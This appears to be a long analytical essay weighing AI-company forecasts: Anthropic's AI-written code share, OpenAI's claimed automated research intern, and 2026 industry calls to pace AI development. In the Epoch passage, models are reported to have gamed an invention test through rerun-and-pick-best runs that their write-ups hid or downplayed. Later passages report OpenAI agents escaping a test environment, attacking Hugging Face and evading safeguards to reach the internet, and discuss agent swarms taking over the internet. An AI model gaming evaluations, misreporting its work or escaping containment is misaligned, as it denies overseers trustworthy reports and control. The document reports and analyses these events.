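Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the most careful scoring of the forecast a little over seven months after Amodei made it. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* starts by supplying the definition that Amodei had left out. It applies the forecast only to Anthropic, which it considers the charitable reading, and counts the kind of code that employees write or might otherwise have written, probably measured by what they merge into a codebase that colleagues use or that runs in a product. It leaves out data that AI generates for training, and probably scripts that someone runs once and throws away.

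Redwood Research then compared Amodei's statements with an Anthropic employee's claim at a conference and with what other employees had said in private. Its estimates are therefore informed guesses, not a count of lines:

- AI wrote about 90% of merged code on a minority of teams.
- Across the whole company, the share of merged code was more like 50%.
- With every useful script included, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

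The first two estimates are compatible. If teams whose code was 90% AI-written produced 30% of the company's merged code, AI would need to have written only 33% of the rest for the company-wide share to reach 50%.

AI's share of all code written, including throwaway code, depends heavily on how much throwaway code there is. Suppose AI wrote 50 of every 100 merged lines and all of the throwaway code. About 67 throwaway lines for every 100 merged lines would raise AI's share to 70%, and 400 would raise it to 90%. In the 90% case, an executive who counted all the code and a critic who counted only merged code could honestly report 90% and 50% for the same week's work.

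Redwood Research concluded that the forecast had not come true, and that AI would take more like 9 to 15 months from March 2025 to reach 90% of code at Anthropic. It read "three to six months" as implying about a 65% chance of success within six months. Redwood thought it would have won a little over one bit of credit from Amodei on the scale that Paul Christiano used for his Olympiad bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky. For example, someone who had given the forecast a 25% chance of success within six months would have put the chance of failure at 75%, compared with Amodei's implied 35%, and won log₂(0.75 ÷ 0.35) = 1.1 bits.

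Redwood Research was less troubled by the missed forecast than by Amodei's failure to admit it. Amodei had incentives to suggest both that he had been right and that AI was advancing quickly, and Redwood Research advised against relying on his offhand remarks, even about simple facts. It also noted that people often misquote him, and that anyone who read his whole exchange with Benioff could get nearly the right idea. It recommended that Anthropic publish the number in a formal document and explain how it was measured.

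### The figures in 2026

In January 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI made even stronger claims about their own work. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that AI had written 100% of his code for more than two months, and "pretty much 100%" at the rest of the company. When Nolan (2026) asked an Anthropic spokesperson about this for *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, the spokesperson gave a company-wide figure of 70% to 90%. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" also claimed 100%, but only for their own code. Enthusiasts are more likely than other engineers to post such figures, so the spokesperson's range is the better guide to a whole company.

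Anthropic has since published the kind of numbers Redwood Research had asked for. In June, it said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged in May. The figure for September was more than 90%, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The site took the figure from Anthropic's amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public.

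| Period | Claude's share of Anthropic's code | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| before February 2025 | low single digits | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | about 50% of merged code | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | 70% to 90% | company spokesperson |
| May 2026 | over 80% of merged code | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | over 90% of contributions | Anthropic's S-1 |

These figures suggest that Anthropic passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after the forecast, rather than the three to six months Amodei predicted. Redwood Research's estimate of 9 to 15 months was much closer, though possibly also a little early.

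Claude may have begun writing 90% of Anthropic's code sooner than the published figures imply. Anthropic explains that its system for crediting lines to Claude misses some, and that the remainder includes code generated by other software. If Claude wrote 80 of every 100 merged lines, other software generated 11 and people typed 9, then Claude wrote about 90% of the lines written by either Claude or a person. In the same document, Anthropic notes that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives both numbers but puts the higher one in the headline.

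AI wrote a much smaller share of code in the wider industry when it was last measured. A January 2026 study in *Science*, cited by Nolan, found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that American programmers posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, and less in other countries. Microsoft put its own share at about 30% in spring 2025. Both figures are old, and the share is probably much higher today, but they are strong evidence that AI was not writing 90% of all code by September 2025.

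AI can also write a high share of code without replacing most of what programmers used to write. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If engineers had kept typing as much as before, Claude would have written the other 87.5%. The S-1 gives a multiple of more than 45 for the third quarter, so Claude's share could have reached about 98% without engineers typing any less. Cherny's account suggests that many engineers do type less, but the percentage alone doesn't show how much of the AI-written code people would otherwise have written themselves.

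Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In its March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its best model as without AI, and the company suspected this was somewhat high. Redwood Research had guessed that productivity would less than double if AI wrote 90% of the code.

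### Early or wrong?

Amodei's defenders can point out that Anthropic was the natural place to look first, because its engineers had the newest models before anyone else, knew how to use them and didn't need a purchasing department's approval. Amodei had also introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which suggests he was describing what he had seen at work. On this view, he was right about the direction, missed the date by about a year, and was much closer than people who thought AI would never write most of a serious company's software.

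Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) goes further and defends the forecast for all code. Its writer had saved the quotation for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but concluded that AI probably was writing 90% or more of all new lines of code by March 2026, because people were using it to make programs that would not otherwise have existed. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but the growth in Anthropic's output makes it plausible.

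The division of labour that Amodei described in the rest of his answer has held up well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

"Early, not wrong" is a fair summary of Amodei's view of the technology, but it is too lenient a verdict on the forecast, which was news because of its dates. An employer who believed those dates in March 2025 and stopped hiring junior programmers for the autumn would have made a serious mistake, even though one unusual company got there the following year. Starting with Anthropic when judging the forecast is also reasonable only if the forecaster says so in advance. If Amodei had said in March that he meant merged code at Anthropic, readers could have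 allowed for his influence over the result, and everyone would have agreed in September that he had missed.

Amodei made a similar forecast in January 2026, when, Nolan reports, he said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. The longer estimate ends in January 2027, and people could easily disagree about what counts as "most or all". Anthropic has meanwhile introduced another measure, and Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports the figure for September. It covers research as well as engineering, so it can't settle the new forecast, but it gives some idea of how far writing code is from directing the work.

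### Did the forecast help itself along?

A confident forecast about a tool can persuade people to use it. Managers who heard that AI would soon write 90% of code may have bought subscriptions for fear of falling behind, and Anthropic could have spent the revenue on better models. Anthropic's staff may also have treated 90% as a target. Redwood Research mentions that employees might use AI as much as possible to learn how to use it or to test their own product, which would raise AI's share of code faster than useful output.

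Good evidence that the forecast had a self-fulfilling effect would need to separate its influence from that of the tools themselves. For example, companies whose managers had heard the forecast might have adopted AI faster than similar companies whose managers hadn't, or might have cited it in purchasing records as a reason to buy. Within Anthropic, an instruction to reach 90% would also be evidence, as would a jump in the share of code written by Claude that no new model could explain.

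No evidence of this kind has come to light. Anthropic's chart of code per engineer turns upward in 2025, when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it, and more steeply in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. This timing suggests that better tools drove adoption. But Claude Code came out only a few weeks before the March 2025 forecast, and the second forecast came in January 2026, so quarterly figures can't rule out some effect from either forecast. Most likely, Amodei made his forecasts because he saw the models improving, and engineers used the models more for the same reason. If so, AI's share of the code would have risen about as much without the forecasts.

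### What the forecast was worth to Anthropic

A forecast can be commercially valuable even if it has almost no effect on whether it comes true. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reports that two companies took 70% of that market. If a chief executive's forecast increased spending in a market that size by 1%, and the executive's company won half of the increase, the company would gain $170 million in sales. A 1% effect would be far too small to notice in any figures for AI's share of code.

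Anthropic depends heavily on this market. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) put Claude Code's recurring revenue at $2.5 billion a year and its share of business spending on coding at 54%. PitchBook's analysts also treated the 80% figure as the strongest internal validation of the product, so a statistic about Anthropic's engineers now serves as an argument for buying its shares. Anthropic published the figure while preparing to go public and urging an industry-wide pause in AI development (Fortune, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as making AI that builds its own successors the core of the business plan. If so, Claude's share of the code measures progress on what investors are paying for.

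Other executives had similar motives. *The new CEO flex* (Goldman, 2025) described bosses boasting about the exact share of work that AI did at their companies. Benioff, one of these bosses, claimed that AI did up to 50% of the work in some of Salesforce's main functions. He interviewed Amodei a few months later, and neither man had much reason to question how the other calculated his figure.

Commercial interest affects some statements more than others, and it doesn't make a number false. Anthropic's written figure for May 2026 was lower than its leaders' spoken estimates, and the company explained what the figure left out. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for a public share offering, gave the September figure. American law lets investors sue over material misstatements in such documents. An executive who exaggerates in a conference interview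 runs much less risk, so the "absolutely true" of October 2025 deserved more doubt than the September figure, which the company published more than a year after the deadline it had missed.

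## OpenAI's published date for an automated research intern

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first milestone.

Amodei made his forecast about code in answer to a question about jobs, but Altman and Pachocki were disclosing dates that OpenAI was already working towards. OpenAI also had much more control over its milestone, because it was building the system and would decide what counted as an intern and whether it had built one.

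### A goal that became a prediction

Altman called the dates internal goals. According to MIT Sloan ME's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, he added that "we may totally fail at this goal" and said OpenAI was disclosing it because the possible effects were so large. Taken literally, his statement is a target rather than a forecast.

Journalists used stronger words. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, wrote that OpenAI was "tracking toward" both systems, which is less definite than the headline. The Information called Pachocki's statement a "very specific prediction" and wrote that OpenAI "expects" to have the systems by those dates. The table compares these wordings and "plausible", another common description of such dates.

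| Wording | What an honest speaker has to believe | What a miss would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| "goal" | the date is worth aiming for | the effort fell short, or priorities changed |
| "plausible" | the chance isn't small, perhaps 20% or more | very little |
| "tracking toward" | the work is on schedule so far | something went wrong later |
| "expects" | success is more likely than not | the speaker may have misjudged the odds |
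| "will have" | success is nearly certain | the speaker was overconfident |

Someone who thought an automated research intern was 40% likely by September 2026 could honestly have called it a goal or a plausible outcome, but couldn't honestly have said they expected it.

Altman's warning that OpenAI might fail also reduced how much reputation he stood to lose. Suppose success would gain him four units of reputation, and a miss would lose him four without the warning but only one with it. The warning then lowers how confident he must be of success for the announcement to be worth making, from 50% to 20%. People also tend to forget such warnings when the goal is met. The day after OpenAI announced its success, Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) reported that Altman had said OpenAI "would have" an intern by September. The warning may have been sincere, but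 it still let Altman take most of the credit for a bold prediction even though his actual prediction was hedged.

### What the goal left open

In his announcement, Altman gave a month for the intern and said it would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips companies use to train and run AI models. He didn't specify which tasks it would have to do, how often it would have to succeed or who would judge.

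The second milestone was only slightly clearer. Bellan's TechCrunch article quotes a description of the researcher as a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". Asked when artificial general intelligence would arrive, Altman said the term had become overloaded. He said OpenAI's goal was to have a true automated researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means" (TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*), so OpenAI had not yet settled the definition.

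OpenAI put resources behind its goals. Its chief scientist writes in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that the company focuses its research on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that increasingly drives its own development, because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. The company gave mathematics a lower priority for the same reason. The Information reported that OpenAI's Mark Chen said in the summer of 2026 that the company would soon spend as much on its researchers' use of Codex, its coding agent, as on hiring them.

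It is harder to tell how much OpenAI changed its plans because of the dates. Altman's $1.4 trillion plan for computing power also had to serve ChatGPT's users, so only part of it counts towards automating research. OpenAI was already focusing heavily on coding models before October 2025, partly because they could help its own researchers. The public dates may mostly have described a plan the company would have followed anyway.

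### "According to our measurements"

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company reached its first goal "according to our measurements". It defines an intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The word is reasonable, since human interns also need clear tasks and supervision. But the definition drops the hundreds of thousands of GPUs and sets no limit on how much direction the system may need.

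OpenAI supported its claim with several measurements of how its research staff used coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with some independence.

| What OpenAI measured | Finding | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| agents' running time | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday by mid-August | a wasted hour counts as much as a useful one |
| daily use of agents, at the prices customers pay | over $600 for the median researcher, over $7,000 at the 90th percentile | this is a cost, not a result |
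| experiments per active experimenter | highest since tracking began in January 2025 | available computing power also grew |
| requests for technical support | falling in one of the main internal channels | this covers only one part of research |
| success on researchers' tasks | generally rising from January to July | an AI classifier judged the outcomes |

The first two rows measure use, and the first is easy to misread. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that OpenAI's agents produced more than three days of "research output" for each day its researchers worked, but OpenAI had measured how long the agents ran. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds one agent-workday, the same as an agent that spends eight hours solving the problem.

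The spending figures do show how heavily researchers use agents. Over 250 working days, $600 a day is $150,000 a year, and $7,000 a day is $1.75 million. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's top users were reaching $23,000 a day by November. Skilled people who keep using agents this much presumably get something from them. But the company pays the bill, so a researcher has little reason to stop when an extra agent is worth less than it costs.

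Even a real gain in one part of research may speed up the whole by much less. If a share f of a project's time goes on work that agents make s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s).

For example, if coding takes 40% of a project's time and becomes ten times as fast, the project goes 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only 1.7 times as fast. OpenAI similarly warns that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become bottlenecks, and that computing power may become one too. It expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for coding and experiments, although many of its staff have the impression that agents are meaningfully speeding up research.

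An experiment can measure progress more directly by holding the task fixed. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a pilot study in which participants were randomly given one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study compares results, but only on one task with a clear measure of success, so it can't show how much faster a whole laboratory works.

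### How much help did the intern need?

The figures on task success are the closest thing to a test of OpenAI's definition. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This is consistent with the claim, because an intern works "under human direction", but it may make the claim less impressive, depending on what the interventions were. Restarting a crashed job would detract from it much less than pointing out that an experiment tests the wrong thing.

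The tasks in that finding also take a day at most, whereas the definition includes work that takes a few days. OpenAI published newer figures in November, two months after it said it had its intern. Udinmwen reports that, without human help, agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

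The success rates leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the true rates could be very different. If 45 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 15 clearly failed and 40 were uncertain, the reported rate would be 45 ÷ 60, or 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and notes that "researcher" covers everyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

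### A company that grades itself

Gear Live objected that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. The grade may still be right, but outsiders have less reason to rely on it.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 60% chance that OpenAI's system would satisfy a fair independent judge. If it would, OpenAI is 95% likely to announce success. If it wouldn't, the loose definition still gives OpenAI a 50% chance of announcing success. After hearing the announcement, the outsider should put the chance that the system is good enough at

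(0.6 × 0.95) ÷ (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 74%.

If an independent judge would pass an inadequate system only 5% of the time, a pass would raise the figure to 97%. An admission of failure by OpenAI would also have been strong evidence, because companies rarely have reason to understate what they have built. In the example, it would have cut the chance from 60% to 13%.

OpenAI may deserve somewhat more trust than the 50% in this example implies. It published the intervention figure, which weakens its case, and explained much of its method. Claiming to be close to self-improving AI can also bring unwelcome attention from regulators. But OpenAI had a date to meet and a very flexible definition, and no outside body checked the underlying data.

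### Epoch AI's test of invention

A month after OpenAI's announcement, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) described a much harder test by Epoch AI. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 a strong existing method for training language models and asked each to invent a better one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. It had to come up with the ideas, write the code, analyse the results and decide what to try next.

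Epoch compared the results with a method that neither model had seen, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper by 11 researchers at ETH Zurich, MIT and other institutions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model gets a single score for each attempt, so it learns little about where it went wrong. The new method also uses written feedback, such as an error message from a program, and the model learns from what it would have done with that feedback.

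Neither model came close to the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but its technique made training much slower and seemed to copy earlier work. The figure was 15% after Epoch compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains that the task's rules didn't allow. Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and choosing the best. This can make a useless method look good. If chance shifts scores with a standard deviation of about one point, the best of ten runs will on average be 1.5 points above the true level. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

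Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training, so they didn't need to come up with its main idea themselves. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the human method, but neither model fully matched the paper's result.

The test still doesn't settle whether OpenAI had an intern in September. Epoch asked for an invention without human help, while OpenAI claimed only that its system could do well-defined tasks under direction. Very few human interns could match 11 experienced researchers in a few days, so failing to do so doesn't disqualify a system as an intern. Epoch also tried only one research problem and used much less computing power than Altman had envisaged, since 200,000 GPUs would use up its 3,000 GPU-hours in 54 seconds.

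The misleading write-ups are more relevant to the intern claim, because a supervisor who has to check all of an assistant's results saves much less time than the assistant's speed suggests. OpenAI's count of interventions doesn't show how long its researchers spent checking results.

Another Epoch project tested models on work that looks more like an intern's job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave them tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, including graphic design and planning research projects. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65% on Epoch's marking scheme. Newer models had arrived by November, but none of the six tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Many interns wouldn't meet it either, and Epoch studies AI rather than building frontier models. These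 results are compatible with OpenAI having a useful automated intern, but they make it unlikely that it could simply replace a junior member of staff.

### What the summer pause could and couldn't delay

OpenAI's leaders could easily have missed their date on purpose, and in the summer of 2026 they paused some of the work needed to meet it. According to Kahn, a group of the company's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

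The pause was real but limited. OpenAI resumed some of its other work under stricter controls, and from 20 July to 6 August it devoted most of the computing power for experiments on Astra-class models to testing safety and security improvements. A two-week pause is also only about 4% of the time from the goal's announcement to the end of September 2026. By its own account, OpenAI still met the deadline more than three weeks early.

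On 7 August, early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led OpenAI to restrict that model further. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2% and made up about 85% of the loss. These figures are enough to work out how much the restriction reduced the total. If x is Astra's share beforehand, then

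0.85 × 0.592 × x = 0.172 × (1 − x),

so x is about 25%. The total therefore fell by only about 2%, even though Astra lost well over half of its share.

A leader's influence therefore depends on what the forecast is about. Altman and Pachocki could have delayed Astra for months if they had been willing to accept the consequences. Delaying OpenAI's research as a whole would have been harder because, as OpenAI acknowledges, researchers quickly found other uses for the chips. To do it, the leaders would have had to leave the chips idle or use them for something that doesn't advance AI. Delaying AI research everywhere would have been harder still, since rivals could have carried on.

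The switch to other models may still have slowed progress. An hour of computing power is probably worth less on an older model than on the best one, or researchers would already have been spending it on older models. The allocation figures therefore show that the pause only slightly reduced the amount of work, but they don't measure how much it reduced the work's value.

### How to read March 2028

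The second date is also a goal, and OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards it. Pachocki came closer to a forecast in an essay he published the same day, where he also asked the industry to slow down. He wrote that internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". His expectation is informative because he has seen results that outsiders haven't. But it doesn't mention March 2028, and it is only about what could happen.

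How fast OpenAI's agents have to improve depends on the starting point. If an intern can do three days of work in September 2026 and a "larger research project" takes three months, or about 60 working days, the length of the tasks has to grow 20-fold in 18 months, doubling about every four months. In November, agents finished two-to-four-hour tasks unaided 46% of the time. Starting from those tasks, the length has to grow 160-fold in 16 months, doubling about every two months. Both calculations assume that a longer task is just more of the same work. Epoch's test suggests that invention may be a separate difficulty, though progress could also speed up as agents do more of the research.

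OpenAI may also change the definition. In 2025 the researcher was supposed to deliver larger projects "autonomously". In September 2026 OpenAI described a system that "can work under human supervision" to advance AI and make it safer. One system could fit both descriptions, but the second is easier to satisfy. An outsider therefore has more reason to expect that OpenAI will announce an automated researcher by March 2028 than that the system will work without much help.

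If OpenAI misses the date, the reason will matter. Pachocki has said that OpenAI will hold back further scaling when safety requires it, and the August restrictions came from evidence that Astra was unusually capable. Say that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that a long pause has a 40% chance of happening if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. News of a long pause should then raise the chance that progress is fast from 50% to

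(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 80%.

A delay caused by a long safety pause would be a sign that the technology had advanced, not stalled. OpenAI could help readers by publishing two probabilities for March 2028, one with such a pause and one without.

OpenAI could also define the test in advance. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than 60 tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one. OpenAI already uses the paper's six main categories to classify what its agents do, so it could specify which tasks its automated researcher must complete and how much human help it may have.

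It would be best to settle this soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Epoch plans to repeat its invention test, and if a model matched a new human method without cheating or help, that would be much better evidence of an automated researcher than another rise in agent-workdays. Until OpenAI commits to a test like this, the March 2028 date is good evidence of what the company is trying to build, but an employer or government that needs a probability will have to estimate its own.

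## Forecasts by AI companies that also ask for a slowdown

In 2026 several leaders of AI companies publicly forecast that AI would improve dangerously fast, and asked governments, rivals or the whole industry to slow it down. Such forecasts are meant to be self-defeating, which means they prompt people to act in ways that stop them from coming true. Similarly, an engineer who warns that a dam will fail within a year hopes that its owners will repair it.

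Unlike the engineer, these leaders are building the technology they warn about, so they could slow some of the work themselves. Their forecasts can also attract investors and make rivals hurry. Even some people who fear the technology see a reason to build it quickly. The blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep open the option for more careful companies to build dangerous AI as fast as they can, then use their lead to make it safe. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is in practice the same as racing to dominate. A forecast of fast progress may therefore help make itself come true by leading engineers to speed up, but it may also prove wrong if it leads legislators to slow them down.

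### What the companies forecast and what they asked for

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said there was a more than 60% chance that an AI would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The next month Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause development. Scientific American reported that, under Anthropic's conditions, the leading laboratories would all have to take part and be able to show that they had slowed.

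On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a one-sentence open letter asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Dario Amodei. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI also signed, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes OpenAI's endorsement of the effort, in which the company said it believed that "at some point in the future" AI development may accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it.

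A signature on this letter is very weak evidence of how fast the signatory expects AI to improve. Suppose building the tools would cost $1 billion and lacking them in an emergency would cost $50 billion. The tools are worth building if the chance of an emergency is above 2%, so someone who thinks an emergency is 5% likely and someone who thinks it is 90% likely could both sincerely sign.

Amodei was more specific in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

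He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

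Pachocki published another essay on 22 November. Sina's *OpenAI首席科学家预警* (2026) reports that he thought AI research might speed up in 2027. He proposed that the leading developers agree on thresholds for their research, tied to specific milestones in understanding and monitoring their models.

Eight days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an outline for legislation. He thought AI might "in the near future" be able to build its successors without any human intervention or understanding. The law he proposed would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait of its own. It had also postponed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to January for its next model.

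In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety grew. OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

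### How much one company's delay can change

Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next frontier Claude model is the clearest case of a company acting on its own warning. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The company also moved more than 100 technical staff off work on more capable models, many of them to alignment, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision.

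The news reports take these dates from Amodei's essay, so they confirm what he announced but not that Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November. A company that was running late for ordinary reasons could present the delay as caution. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, and the evaluators it has since let in could check whether it did.

Even a genuine delay may have little effect on AI as a whole. If rivals carry on at the same speed, then

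delay to the first such model from anyone = the company's own delay or its lead, whichever is smaller.

| Anthropic's lead over the next company | Delay to Anthropic's model | Delay to the first such model from anyone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 3 weeks | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |
| none, because a rival is ahead | 6 weeks | none |

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That closeness makes the delay a real sacrifice for Anthropic, but it also limits how much the delay slows everyone else. Amodei has almost complete influence over when Anthropic starts training, but much less over when any company first builds a model as powerful as the delayed one.

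A single signatory of the July letter has far less influence than that. Without that person, the letter would still have had 1,133 signatories, and an engineer who resigns can usually be replaced. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that people who quit and raise the alarm do have an effect. If so, the effect comes mostly from publicity rather than lost labour, and a well-known researcher will get more publicity than a new recruit.

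A thousand signatories who work at several competing companies could in principle slow all of those companies at once by stopping work together, which no chief executive can do. None of the companies would then gain much on the others. But the signatories only asked the government for help. By contrast, the hundreds of OpenAI employees who demanded Altman's return in 2023 threatened to leave, and a single board could meet their demand. Even a joint strike would leave companies elsewhere free to catch up.

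Competition affects the companies' choices as well as the results. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a well-known problem in game theory. Suppose each of two companies values the possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

A company does better by racing whether its rival slows down (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). Yet both companies would rather slow down together, for 3 each, than race for 1 each. So a company can keep racing while sincerely asking for a law that slows everyone down. But a company that only wants its rivals to slow down would ask for the same law.

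The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days fits this pattern, and Reuters attributes it to pressure from competition and investors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that Anthropic can no longer stop, the shorter waits would add up to only 6 × 14 = 84 days. The waits Amodei wants in law would total 360 to 540 days. Both figures are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep using older models during the waits.

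Häggström thinks a company in this position should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues that this would backfire. On this view, a company can take expensive precautions only if it has a lead. If the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a middle course in which one company stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and starts again if the others don't follow. This limits how much the company loses if no one else stops. It would also be good evidence that the company is sincere, because a company that only wanted its rivals to slow down would have little reason to go first. Irving concedes that the evidence on whether rivals are following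 would be ambiguous, and that companies rarely act on such evidence. Anthropic's delay also involves moving staff to alignment, but its length depends on Anthropic's own progress rather than on what its rivals do.

### Warning, advertisement or bid for favourable rules

Many observers doubt that the companies mean what they say. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that Anthropic's June proposal wasn't "a genuine call to slow down" and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

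The warnings may be a form of advertising, since a system that could take over the internet also sounds capable of doing a customer's accounting. The timing sometimes supports this suspicion. OpenAI published its figures on faster research on the same day in September as Pachocki's appeal for a slowdown, as Constantin (2026) notes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares had been on the market for 11 days when Amodei announced the training delay, and that they rose about 8% in early trading. Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to cost much, though one morning's price can't show why they were buying.

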